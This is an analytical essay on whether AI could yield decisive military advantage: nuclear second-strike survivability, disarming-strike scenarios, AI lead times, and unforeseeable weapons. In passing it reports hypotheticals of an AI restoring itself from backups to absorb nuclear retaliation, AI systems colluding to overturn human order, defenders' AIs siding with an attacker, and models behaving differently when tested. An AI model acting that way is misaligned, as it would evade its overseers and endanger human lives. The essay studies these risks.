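Drones that could occupy a defeated country would not protect their owner's cities from that country's nuclear missiles. A state has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to do unacceptable damage in return. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, compares great-power war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the prize. Between states with secure second strikes, a serious conflict is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side that cares more can outbid a stronger one.

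North Korea is the standard example of a weaker state protected by nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy pointed out on 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its economic strength, yet have little ability to make it do things it strongly opposes. A new weapon that left North Korea's missiles intact would add to an advantage that already does little to compel it.

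A secure second-strike capability protects only what its owner would risk destruction to defend. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a blog post, a state with much better AI could make a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war, while its rival's economy fell further behind, though it is very hard to predict which demand would start a war. This approach would take years and require a superior economy, so AI would not be decisive on its own.

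To dominate a nuclear state outright, an attacker has to destroy the state's weapons before they can be launched, or stop the ones that survive. A serious attempt would probably do both.

### How the weapons survive

The largest nuclear powers spread their weapons across several kinds of launcher, so an attacker has to solve several different problems within the same few minutes.

| Force | How it survives | What the attacker needs |
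|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Reinforced concrete, and the ability to launch within minutes | Almost direct hits before the order to launch |
| Missiles on trucks | Movement, camouflage, tunnels and decoys | Each truck's position when the warhead lands |
| Submarines | Quietness and the size of the ocean | The position of every submarine at sea |
| Bombers | Taking off before the missiles arrive | Very little warning |
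| Command systems | Deep bunkers, aircraft, separate networks and orders written in advance | A way to block every route by which an order could reach a weapon |

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find, because seawater blocks radar and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern ones are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. Winter-Levy says one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed one might see their own country destroyed in retaliation.

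Killing the leaders may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that an attack has destroyed Britain. The Soviet Union built the Dead Hand system to trigger retaliation if the national leadership appeared to be gone. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. American nuclear command runs on more than 150 systems, so hackers would have to break many of them at once, using software they could never test on the real networks. Fearon expects the effects of such an attack to be temporary, and thinks governments can reduce the danger by separating these systems more strictly from other networks. A cyberattack could still delay the order to retaliate, and even a few minutes would help an attacker a great deal.

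In peacetime most of these forces are much easier to hit. Russia and China usually keep their missile trucks in garrisons, bombers sit at known airfields, and most submarines are in port. Pimpale therefore thinks an attack "out of the blue" is the most feasible kind. The attacker would have to find the handful of submarines at sea and destroy them and everything else before the victim could respond. Missiles from the attacker's own submarines near the victim's coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while the victim's leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a launch. In a crisis, when a government has most reason to consider such an attack, the trucks and submarines disperse and the attack becomes much harder.

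### The case that hiding is getting harder

Experts have overestimated how well nuclear forces can be hidden. In the 1950s, many strategists at RAND thought the United States could not locate Soviet air bases. The US government was already finding them, partly by questioning more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that outside experts later made the same mistake about submarines. Early Soviet missile submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to come within range of the United States. The US Navy listened for them with seabed microphones that could detect a submarine hundreds of miles away, and sent its own submarines to follow them. In 1970, American submarines collided at least three times with Soviet submarines they were following.

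The Soviet Union adapted in the 1970s by building longer-range missiles, so that its submarines could threaten America from protected waters near home. The Americans then developed ways to hunt the submarines there. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, said his forces could "do a body count and know exactly where they were." Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular time.

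Missile trucks are difficult targets for a different reason: they can drive away after a satellite has photographed them. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles without one confirmed kill. Long and Green consider this a poor guide to nuclear war, because the Americans had not studied the Scuds' habits beforehand and because a nuclear attacker who knows roughly where a truck is can bombard the whole area. But in the 1980s the United States aimed only to be able to destroy 50 to 75 percent of Soviet mobile missiles, which would have left plenty for retaliation.

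Silos have lost more of their protection as missiles have become more accurate. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate that one warhead from an American submarine missile had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. If an attacker fired one warhead at each of 200 silos, about 182 would have survived in 1985 and about 20 in 2017. At the 2017 rate, about two would survive an attack with two warheads per silo, if the warheads fail independently.

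Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, conclude that nuclear deterrence is "neither automatic nor permanent," but they expect the strongest countries to keep forces that can survive and only weaker ones to struggle. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines are vulnerable. That objection does not apply to countries with a few noisy submarines or none.

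### Pimpale's strike

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) and Pimpale's longer analysis of the same question present the most detailed scenario for AI. It is set in the mid-2030s and does not require superintelligence. One country's AI does most of the engineering for new weapons and makes them about ten times cheaper. That country can then afford systems that engineers already know how to design but that have always cost too much.

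Radar satellites would look for the faint wakes that moving submarines leave on the surface in some conditions. Other satellites would use laser pulses, which can reveal even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Both would detect a submarine only briefly, so underwater drones would have to follow it. About 100,000 interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that were still launched. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to be able to do this.

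Some of these costs have already fallen without much help from AI. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) compare two French imaging satellites in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. One from the late 1980s weighed 1,800 kilograms and cost $200 million, while a current one weighs 110 kilograms, costs less than $5 million and takes much more detailed images. The price of launching a kilogram into low orbit has fallen from about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle to about $1,500. But they add that cheap satellites also help defenders, because a country can replace a few large early-warning satellites with many small ones that are harder to destroy.

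A further tenfold fall in costs is the weakest step in Pimpale's argument. In the accounts he uses from two launch companies, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending, administration 21 to 22 percent, and production and launches the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to make production and parts much cheaper. Pimpale has some evidence that it could. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing, spread over very few units.

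### Ten submarines

Suppose ten missile submarines are at sea and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all ten | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 35 percent | 1 |
| 95 percent | 60 percent | 0.5 |
| 99 percent | 90 percent | 0.1 |
| 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 0.01 |

An attacker with an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines has a 40 percent chance of missing at least one. To be 99 percent confident of destroying all ten, the attacker needs about a 99.9 percent chance against each.

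These figures would change if the attempts succeeded or failed together. If a new sensor either finds every submarine or finds none, and has a 95 percent chance of working, the chance of destroying all ten rises from 60 to 95 percent. The average number of survivors is still half a submarine, but all ten now have a 5 percent chance of surviving together, with perhaps 2,000 warheads between them. An attacker who could not bear to lose even one city would prefer these odds, but would still risk national destruction.

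He would also have to trust the 95 percent figure, and Fearon objects that no test could confirm it. Lalwani asks what an American president would do if an adviser said that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 percent certainty. The president would have to trust that the system had detected every deception, and then launch hundreds or thousands of warheads on that basis.

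### Decoys and sensors

Defenders can make the search harder without matching the attacker's AI. They can hang netting over roads, build dummy missile trucks, drive the real ones faster, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. A colleague of Fearon's suggests that if AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies could not follow them.

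Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, goes further in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). By Fearon's account, Geist argues that even a quantum computer may be unable to combine data from many different sensors well enough for a disarming strike. The number of ways to match signals to objects grows so fast that the problem becomes intractable, and defenders can make it harder by adding decoys.

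This argument is stronger here than on an ordinary battlefield. An army can do well there with a good approximate answer, but an attacker with an approximate answer to where ten submarines are may miss one. The argument does not rule out a successful strike, though, because a problem that is intractable in general can still have easy cases. A noisy submarine leaving a port that the enemy watches may be one. Winter-Levy thinks the technical problems are very hard but says he is not sure he would go as far as Geist.

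### Stopping what survives

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect strike. Suppose the attacker also has a 90 percent chance of stopping everything fired by any of the ten submarines that survives. Each submarine then has a 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5 percent, chance of surviving and hitting the attacker, and the attacker's chance of escaping unharmed rises from 60 percent to 0.995¹⁰, or about 95 percent.

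A modern Russian submarine carries 16 missiles, so a 90 percent chance of stopping them all would require about a 99.3 percent chance of stopping each one. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting. If it fired four at each warhead, it would stop each one about 96 percent of the time, but it would run out after 11 warheads and have only about a 63 percent chance of stopping all 11. The interceptors also have to distinguish real warheads from decoys, which are much cheaper than interceptors.

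An interceptor in orbit can attack a missile soon after launch, before it releases its warheads and decoys. But at any moment, most interceptors are over the wrong part of the Earth. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. At that ratio, Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 missiles launched together from one area, enough to counter several surviving submarines. Missiles that climb faster would require many times as many interceptors. If they required five times as many, 100,000 could stop only about 12 missiles, fewer than the 16 on one Russian submarine.

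Estimates of the cost of missile defence differ enormously. Winter-Levy cites a figure of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even with a tenfold saving, that limited system would cost $350 billion. Pimpale thinks AI could bring the cost of his whole constellation within normal superpower defence budgets. Nobody has built such a system at scale, so both estimates are forecasts.

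A perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear bombs delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean and explode off a port. Fearon adds that a state worried about its missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's territory before any war, as traffickers have done with drugs and Ukraine has done with drones. The attacker could try to intercept these devices too, but would have to know how many there were.

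Rivals would also see 100,000 interceptors going into orbit, and would have years to add missiles, hide bombs or attack the satellites. Better software for finding submarines in data a country already collects might leave no visible sign. A secret breakthrough in finding weapons is therefore more plausible than a secret shield, but without the shield it would have to find almost all of them.

### Would partial success pay?

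China has about 600 warheads. If an attacker destroyed 90 percent of them, about 60 would remain. Most academic theorists of deterrence think this would not be a victory, because a few dozen warheads could wreck the United States. American policy has long been based on a different view, known as damage limitation, that losing twenty cities is much worse than losing two.

Both views can be right, depending on whether the attacker expects a nuclear war anyway. Suppose a rival could destroy 100 of a country's cities by striking first, but only 5 if the country struck first. If the chance that the rival is about to attack is *q*, the country would lose 100*q* cities on average by waiting and 5 by striking. A government that counted only its own cities would do better to strike whenever *q* was above 5 percent. If the rival could still destroy 80 cities after being struck, the threshold would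 be 80 percent. In calm times *q* is close to zero, so a partly effective strike gains nothing. In a crisis *q* might pass 5 percent, and the rival's leaders, who can make the same calculation, would have more reason to launch before they lost their weapons.

Fearon thinks a planned attack in peacetime is unlikely, and worries more about two frightened governments in a crisis. The historical evidence supports him on the first point. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 suggested, on generous assumptions, that a new missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos, at a time when the US Navy could track almost all Soviet missile submarines. The United States did not attack, nor had it during its atomic monopoly. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes an optimistic school,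 which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters because a small probability of retaliation is frightening enough.

The threat of retaliation might not deter some attackers. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argued that an AI could accept the loss of 99 percent of its own side, because it could restore itself from backups and rebuild from the remaining 1 percent. Such an AI would not need a 99.9 percent chance of success against each submarine. It could attack at 95 percent, or much less, and absorb the retaliation. The author replied that states could become similar, since leaders whose economy no longer needed workers would have less reason to protect them.

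If the surviving machines doubled every year, they would need just under seven years to recover from 1 percent. An AI that still depended on human technicians would probably not survive the exchange. The reader also assumed that the enemy would be completely destroyed, which would require the AI to stop human survivors from attacking its machines while they were still few.

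## How large a lead is needed when defenders also have AI

In Pimpale's scenario for a disarming strike, the attacker has much better AI than its victim. If the victim's AI were equally good, it could design decoys and quieter submarines about as fast as the attacker designed sensors. The outcome depends on the gap between the attacker's AI and the defenders', because even a very capable system may win little against opponents who recently got a similar one. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence improves military power gradually, rivals with their own projects can stay roughly level, so the first developer gains a decisive advantage only from a very rapid jump.

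In the hypothetical 30-day attack from the first section, defenders with a software fix needed 35 days to respond, including 20 to devise the fix. If their AI cuts that to 2 days, they can respond in 17. But if the countermeasure is equipment that takes 90 days to field, the same AI shortens their response only from 115 days to 97.

### Cold War leads

Bostrom compared when the United States and the Soviet Union acquired six technologies that both considered strategically important. His figures are very approximate.

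| Technology | Months between the first and second superpower |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 60 |

Some of these gaps depend on what counts as the same technology. The Soviet Union tested a partly fusion-powered bomb nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb test, but its first test of the more powerful two-stage type came about three years after the American one. In many of the six cases, the second country benefited from spying and published research. None of the leads, including the five-year lead in missiles with several warheads, gave the leading country control of the other superpower.

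Bostrom compares a project's lead with the length of the "takeoff", the time AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it. If a takeoff lasts weeks, a project with a lead of a few months will probably finish before the next one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper on whether a single AI system would end up dominant, also compares how fast the first system gains power with the lag before the second.

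Suppose two developers follow the same path four months apart. If the power of their AI doubles every three months, the leader's AI is always about 2.5 times as powerful as the follower's. With monthly doubling the ratio is 16, and with weekly doubling it is more than 100,000. A four-month lag could therefore be minor or catastrophic, depending on how fast AI is improving and how long it can keep doing so.

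### How far apart developers are in 2026

Anyone can download an open-weight AI model, whereas companies run closed models on their own servers. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index of general capability from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI earlier estimated the lag at three months. The lag is longer in some fields. *Open-weight models*, also from Epoch AI, puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

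These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warned that private tests could overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade them.

A lag measured back to when the leader reached the follower's current level also does not show how long the follower will need to catch up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on another general index 3.4 months after a closed model had reached that level. By then the best closed model scored 60, and nobody could know when an open model would match it.

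The strongest open models in 2026 come from Chinese companies and the strongest closed ones from American companies, so these lags also suggest a rough American lead over China of between three months and about a year. In the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, the best American models did far better than China's Kimi K3 at a simulated network attack, but that gap is hard to convert into months.

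All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. A company or government with a much better private model would have a longer lead than the comparisons show, and American developers have already limited their strongest cyber models to small groups. But the lag also protects defenders against most attackers, because a terrorist group using an open model would face governments and companies that could have been using something better for months. Only the leading developers, the state that controls them, or their AI could have a lead over everyone.

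### What six months is worth

If AI makes the leader's research five times as fast as today's, the leader does two and a half years' worth of research at today's pace in six months. At twenty times the speed, it does ten years' worth. These figures assume that the follower does the same research six months later and gets none of the leader's results before then.

Research is only part of making a weapon. Suppose a new weapon would normally take ten years, five for research and five for building, testing and deploying it. If research became twenty times as fast and everything else stayed the same, the project would still take 5.25 years. The table shows what a six-month lead would then be worth, in years of normal progress towards a finished weapon.

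| Speed of research | Research lead | Lead in finished weapons, if building stays at normal speed | Lead in finished weapons, if building is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 0.7 years |
| 5 times | 2.5 years | 0.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 20 times | 10 years | 1 year | 1.8 years |

If research runs twenty times faster, a six-month lead is worth ten years of research but only one or two years of progress in deployed technology. For a weapon made only of software, the lead would be closer to ten years. The gap between the two figures would also narrow if AI-run factories could build much faster, as they might in an industrial explosion.

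AI developers have published some evidence about their own speed. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate this work. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set its priorities. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully.

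None of these figures measures research speed. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do 80 percent of the work instantly to make research five times as fast, and 95 percent to make it twenty times as fast. On this evidence, research in 2026 is much closer to its normal speed than to five times that speed. But the share rose from 1 to 26 percent in six months, so it may not stay low for long. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI that can replace human researchers to make decades of progress in years or months.

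### Whether a small lead is enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, which he puts at 20 to 30 years of military technology. He imagines AI compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. At a little over ten times the normal pace, a three-year lead would equal more than 30 years of normal progress, but a one-year lead would equal only a little over ten, well short of the coalition's advantage.

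He adds that a lead of months might be enough if AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time. The AI's owner could use superhuman hacking to shut down armed forces without such AI, or threaten every opposing leader with small drones. He also thinks a lead of a couple of years would let the owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces without serious losses.

The Gulf War is weaker support for this than it seems. Biddle's simulations suggest that the coalition's technology was so devastating partly because of Iraqi mistakes. The time needed to prepare an attack is a bigger problem. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike. A rival six months behind would have equally good AI for all but the first six months of that period, though it would still have to notice the preparations and respond.

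Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that a small lead could be enough even without a sudden jump in AI. He supposes that AI brings something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thinks that at several points in the last 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world could have conquered it. His example is the Germany of 1939 fighting the whole world of 1910. At that pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and he gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project could get one.

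He overstated a six-month lead by equating it with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, when his own factors give 5 to 50. Six months would equal 30 years only if progress were at least 60 times faster. The German example also assumes that the leader already has its arsenal, because the whole country goes back in time with its tanks, aircraft and factories. A developer with a six-month lead in AI would have better designs but would still have to build the weapons.

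Kokotajlo later withdrew part of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 new ideas a year, the rival is three years behind. If public research then speeds everyone up tenfold, the rival gains 300 ideas a year, and the same 90 ideas are a lead of less than four months.

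The six-month lead above is worth ten years of research only if the leader keeps its discoveries to itself. If 90 percent of the ideas came from public research, the leader would be ahead by only about one year of research. Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive lead is possible if progress is unevenly spread, and guesses that a single corporation starting with 30 percent of the strategically relevant research would probably have enough for one.

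Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose forecast Kokotajlo started from, was more sceptical about small organisations. In Grace's online discussion, he calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if it became 1,000 times as productive. He thought a company might gain a decisive advantage if AI research suddenly became the most valuable resource in the world, raising the company's share of all resources from 0.01 percent to 90 percent. Without such rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano later agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

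Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead would be enough. In their example, where AI improves through numbered levels, the owner of a level 30 system might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29, and a 15-level lead is hard to get. They also think military strength depends heavily on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which better AI cannot quickly supply while robotics lags.

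They accept that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could open a gap of many levels. But they argue that such rapid progress would make the leading country more likely to lose control of its AI, and with it the advantage. This is a good reason for a government not to race, but it should not reassure defenders much, because the escaped AI might then have the lead.

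### When both sides invest more

The balance between attack and defence can shift even when both sides have equal AI. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2021) argues that when both sides invest more, the extra investment often helps attackers at first and defenders later. For example, a small army cannot guard a long border, so an invader can concentrate its troops at an unguarded point. When both armies are large enough, the defender can guard the whole border.

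They apply the same idea to software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it alone finds.

| Chance that the attacker finds each flaw | Chance that the defender finds each flaw | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 percent | 9 |
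| 50 percent | 50 percent | 25 |
| 90 percent | 90 percent | 9 |
| 99 percent | 99 percent | 1 |
| 99 percent | 90 percent | 10 |
| 99 percent | 50 percent | 50 |

In the first four rows, the two sides are equally good. The attacker does best when both are mediocre and worst when both are excellent. In the last three rows, the attacker is excellent but has 1, 10 or 50 usable flaws, depending on the defender.

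An attacker may need only one usable flaw to get into a network, so even near-perfect defenders remain vulnerable. The example also assumes that the defender's repairs reach every machine and that nobody adds new flaws. Outside software, defenders may never reach the stage where more investment favours them, because better AI does not shorten a border or reduce the number of buildings that need air filters.

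### Theft, copying and sabotage

An AI model is a file, so a thief who copies it gets years of research at once. By contrast, the Soviet Union still needed plutonium after its spies stole bomb designs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose top level would stop a top-priority operation by a powerful state. They say that observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and that reaching four or five would take much longer than a few months. A rival that stole the newest model every six months would be three months behind on average, if it had enough chips to run the model.

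Aschenbrenner also considers theft the biggest threat to the American lead. If China stole an AI system able to do AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion and might overtake the United States by taking fewer precautions. Kokotajlo is less worried, because he expects research to speed up much more than spying, which depends on people and institutions that change slowly. His reasoning seems right for spies who report what they see, but less so for the theft of a whole model.

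A rival can also copy a model without breaking in, by training its own model on the answers of a better one. This is called distillation, and the rival can often buy the answers through an ordinary subscription. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite an argument that each further improvement at the frontier takes more computing power and data than the last, so catching up takes less of both than leading. But Bostrom points out that a developer who falls too far behind may not understand or be able to use what the leader has found.

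A rival that cannot keep up may try to slow the leader down. Katzke and Futerman argue that if states believe superintelligence will be decisive, they have reason to attack the project before it is finished, while they can still deter its owner. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that a government would attack a nuclear power over something its leaders probably regard as science fiction, but they think clear signs of an intelligence explosion could change this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that bombing data centres would only delay progress, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without the largest ones. A delay may be enough for a defender who is only a few months behind.

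### AI that defenders do not use or cannot trust

Governments and companies often take a long time to adopt AI they could already buy. If a country's best available model is four months behind the attacker's, and its power companies take another 18 months to approve and install it, the country is defending its grid with AI that is 22 months behind. If research runs at five times today's speed, that gap equals about nine years of progress at today's speed. An AI acting for itself would avoid the delays that a government attacker would face in its own ministries.

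Some defenders cannot buy access to the best AI, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June 2026. By Epoch AI's estimate, a country limited to open models would be six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities. Letting everyone use the best models would remove that lag for attackers as well as defenders.

Defenders also need AI that works as intended when someone tries to fool it. Rendall and colleagues point out that adversaries can manipulate frontier systems with clever inputs, and that officials who fail to see this may rely on AI too much in a crisis. Frontier models can also often detect tests, and sometimes behave differently as a result. A model that passes every test might therefore still fail in an attack.

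If the attacker is itself an AI, some of the defenders' systems might take its side, and improving those systems would then help the attacker. Kokotajlo, replying to a comment on his review, imagined powerful AI systems deciding together to overturn the human order. Copies of one model would be the most likely to cooperate, since they would probably have the same aims.

Defenders could reduce this danger by using models from several developers, or by relying on older, weaker ones they understand better. But either choice would put some of their AI further behind the attacker's. If research ran at twenty times today's speed, a defender who spent three months checking a new model before using it would give an attacker who skipped the checks a lead equal to five years of research at today's speed.

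## The argument from technologies nobody can foresee

People can already describe drone swarms and disarming strikes, so they can also describe defences against them. But a superintelligence might build something that nobody has thought of. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

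### The argument step by step

1. Weapons exploit facts about nature, and people who don't know the facts cannot think of the weapons. In 1825 nobody knew that atoms have nuclei or that radio waves exist, so no general could have listed the atomic bomb or radar.
2. The general's failure to list these weapons was no sign that they were impossible.
3. Science is unfinished, and a superintelligence would learn the rest much faster than people can.
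4. So our failure to name the weapon it would use against us is no sign that there isn't one.
5. We can predict who will win without predicting how. A person who plays chess against the best program cannot foresee its moves, but can be sure of losing.

Yudkowsky made the same points in earlier essays. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he imagined showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not understand why cold air came out, because the design relies on laws of physics they didn't know. He also treats any plan he can think of himself, such as microscopic machines built from mail-order DNA, as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so refuting one such plan does little to refute his argument.

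The failure to name a decisive weapon is weak evidence that none exists. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such a weapon exists, and a 20 percent chance that people would have thought of it by now if it did. Since nobody has, the 50 percent should fall to about 44 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that this is a small change.

The chess comparison is weaker. People are sure the program will win because it has won thousands of games, each time starting with the same pieces as its opponent. Even the best program cannot win with only a king, because a king alone cannot give checkmate. An AI that starts with some rented computers and no factories has fewer resources than the governments it faces, and the dispute is about how much it needs to win. The air conditioner example partly answers this objection, because in the real world the cleverer side may find actions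 that the other side did not know were possible.

Such moves are more likely in some fields than in others. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that a superintelligence would very probably not overturn the known laws of physics, so its inventions might look familiar. Physicists can account for almost everything at the energies of everyday life, but nobody can explain in detail how a cell or a brain works. An unforeseen weapon would therefore more likely be a disease or a way of manipulating people than a new kind of ray.

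### Two centuries behind, or six months

Weapons that nobody has yet imagined are almost certainly possible, but one of them could defeat the world on its own only if it also passed the six tests, from speed of deployment to holding the result. A modern army would obviously crush Napoleon's, but it would rely on tanks, fuel and ammunition from factories that took generations to build. A single modern engineer who arrived in 1825 with all of today's knowledge would spend years making decent steel and machine tools before he could make a tank. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists this among the limits on any superintelligence, since building even a physically possible design takes time, energy and materials. Yudkowsky and Soares's book uses the Aztecs as an example of people who could not have imagined guns, but by Kokotajlo's (2020) count, the army that defeated them was made up mostly of local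 allies.

A rival who is only slightly behind also knows most of the same science. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and within months physicists in several countries saw that it might make a bomb possible. When American journals stopped publishing on fission, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred from this that the Americans must be working on a weapon, and he wrote to Stalin to say so in 1942.

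Near-equals do sometimes surprise each other. Germany did not expect the British 10-centimetre radar of 1943, although two Soviet engineers had published a design for its key component in an open journal in 1940. Britain still needed aircraft and escort ships to exploit the surprise.

If AI made research twenty times as fast, a rival six months behind would lack discoveries that would take ten years at today's pace. Ten years before the first atomic bomb, no physicist knew about fission. This is the strongest argument that even a close rival might not see the weapon coming. But the United States still had to spend about $2 billion and employ more than 100,000 people to turn fission into bombs.

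### Fearon's objection

Fearon, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, complains of "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. To the suggestion that AI could seize a country's nuclear command system, he answers that the country could disconnect the system from outside networks. He has no answer if the AI could then brainwash or extort the people who run the system, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the world's five biggest problems by then. He thinks that if people may suppose any capability that physics allows, they can invent endless threats, and nobody can protect against them all.

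Fearon adds that the only rational policy would then be to destroy all such AI work everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He means this to show that the starting point is useless, but Yudkowsky would largely accept the conclusion. In *Time* magazine in 2023, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, and for governments to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. Fearon's objection is stronger against supporters of the dominance doctrine, who believe in unstoppable weapons and still want to race for them.

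Jon Lindsay, who studied Stuxnet, makes a related complaint in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025). He invokes the "principle of explosion", the rule of logic that anything follows from contradictory premises. His example is a book co-written by Henry Kissinger, which predicts both that AI will leave leaders unable to trust their best intelligence and that machines will kill with little uncertainty. These predictions are compatible, since one country could forge the signals its enemy relies on while aiming its own weapons accurately. Lindsay's remark that companies and defence contractors profit from stories of all-powerful AI is a better reason for suspicion, but it hardly applies to Yudkowsky, who wants to shut the industry down.

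### What a superintelligence could not do

Fearon therefore tries to set limits on what a superintelligence could do, and admits that they are loose. He starts with the laws of physics, which rule out faster-than-light travel.

His next limit is randomness. Suppose a general chooses among four lines of attack by tossing two coins in a locked room. An AI that can block only one line will guess right a quarter of the time, however clever it is. But an AI with enough drones to block all four does not need to guess, and one that has bugged the room can learn the choice by listening.

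Complexity and missing information also limit prediction. Fearon doubts that any AI could predict whether the United States and China will be at war in a given year. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so better measurement extends forecasts only slightly. If errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten doublings, or 20 days. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, which might make people hard to predict, but it leaves open whether the brain as a whole is chaotic. A reader replied that people still achieve improbable things on purpose, such as getting to the Moon. An attacker can often control events without predicting them far ahead, by correcting each error as it appears, as a thermostat does.

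The last limit Fearon describes is the need for coordination, which slows new policies as well as new weapons. He cites Arrow's theorem, which proves that no rule for combining individual preferences into a group decision can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. This would be an obstacle for an AI that wanted to run a perfect democracy, but not for one that intended to dictate, because it would not need to combine anyone's preferences.

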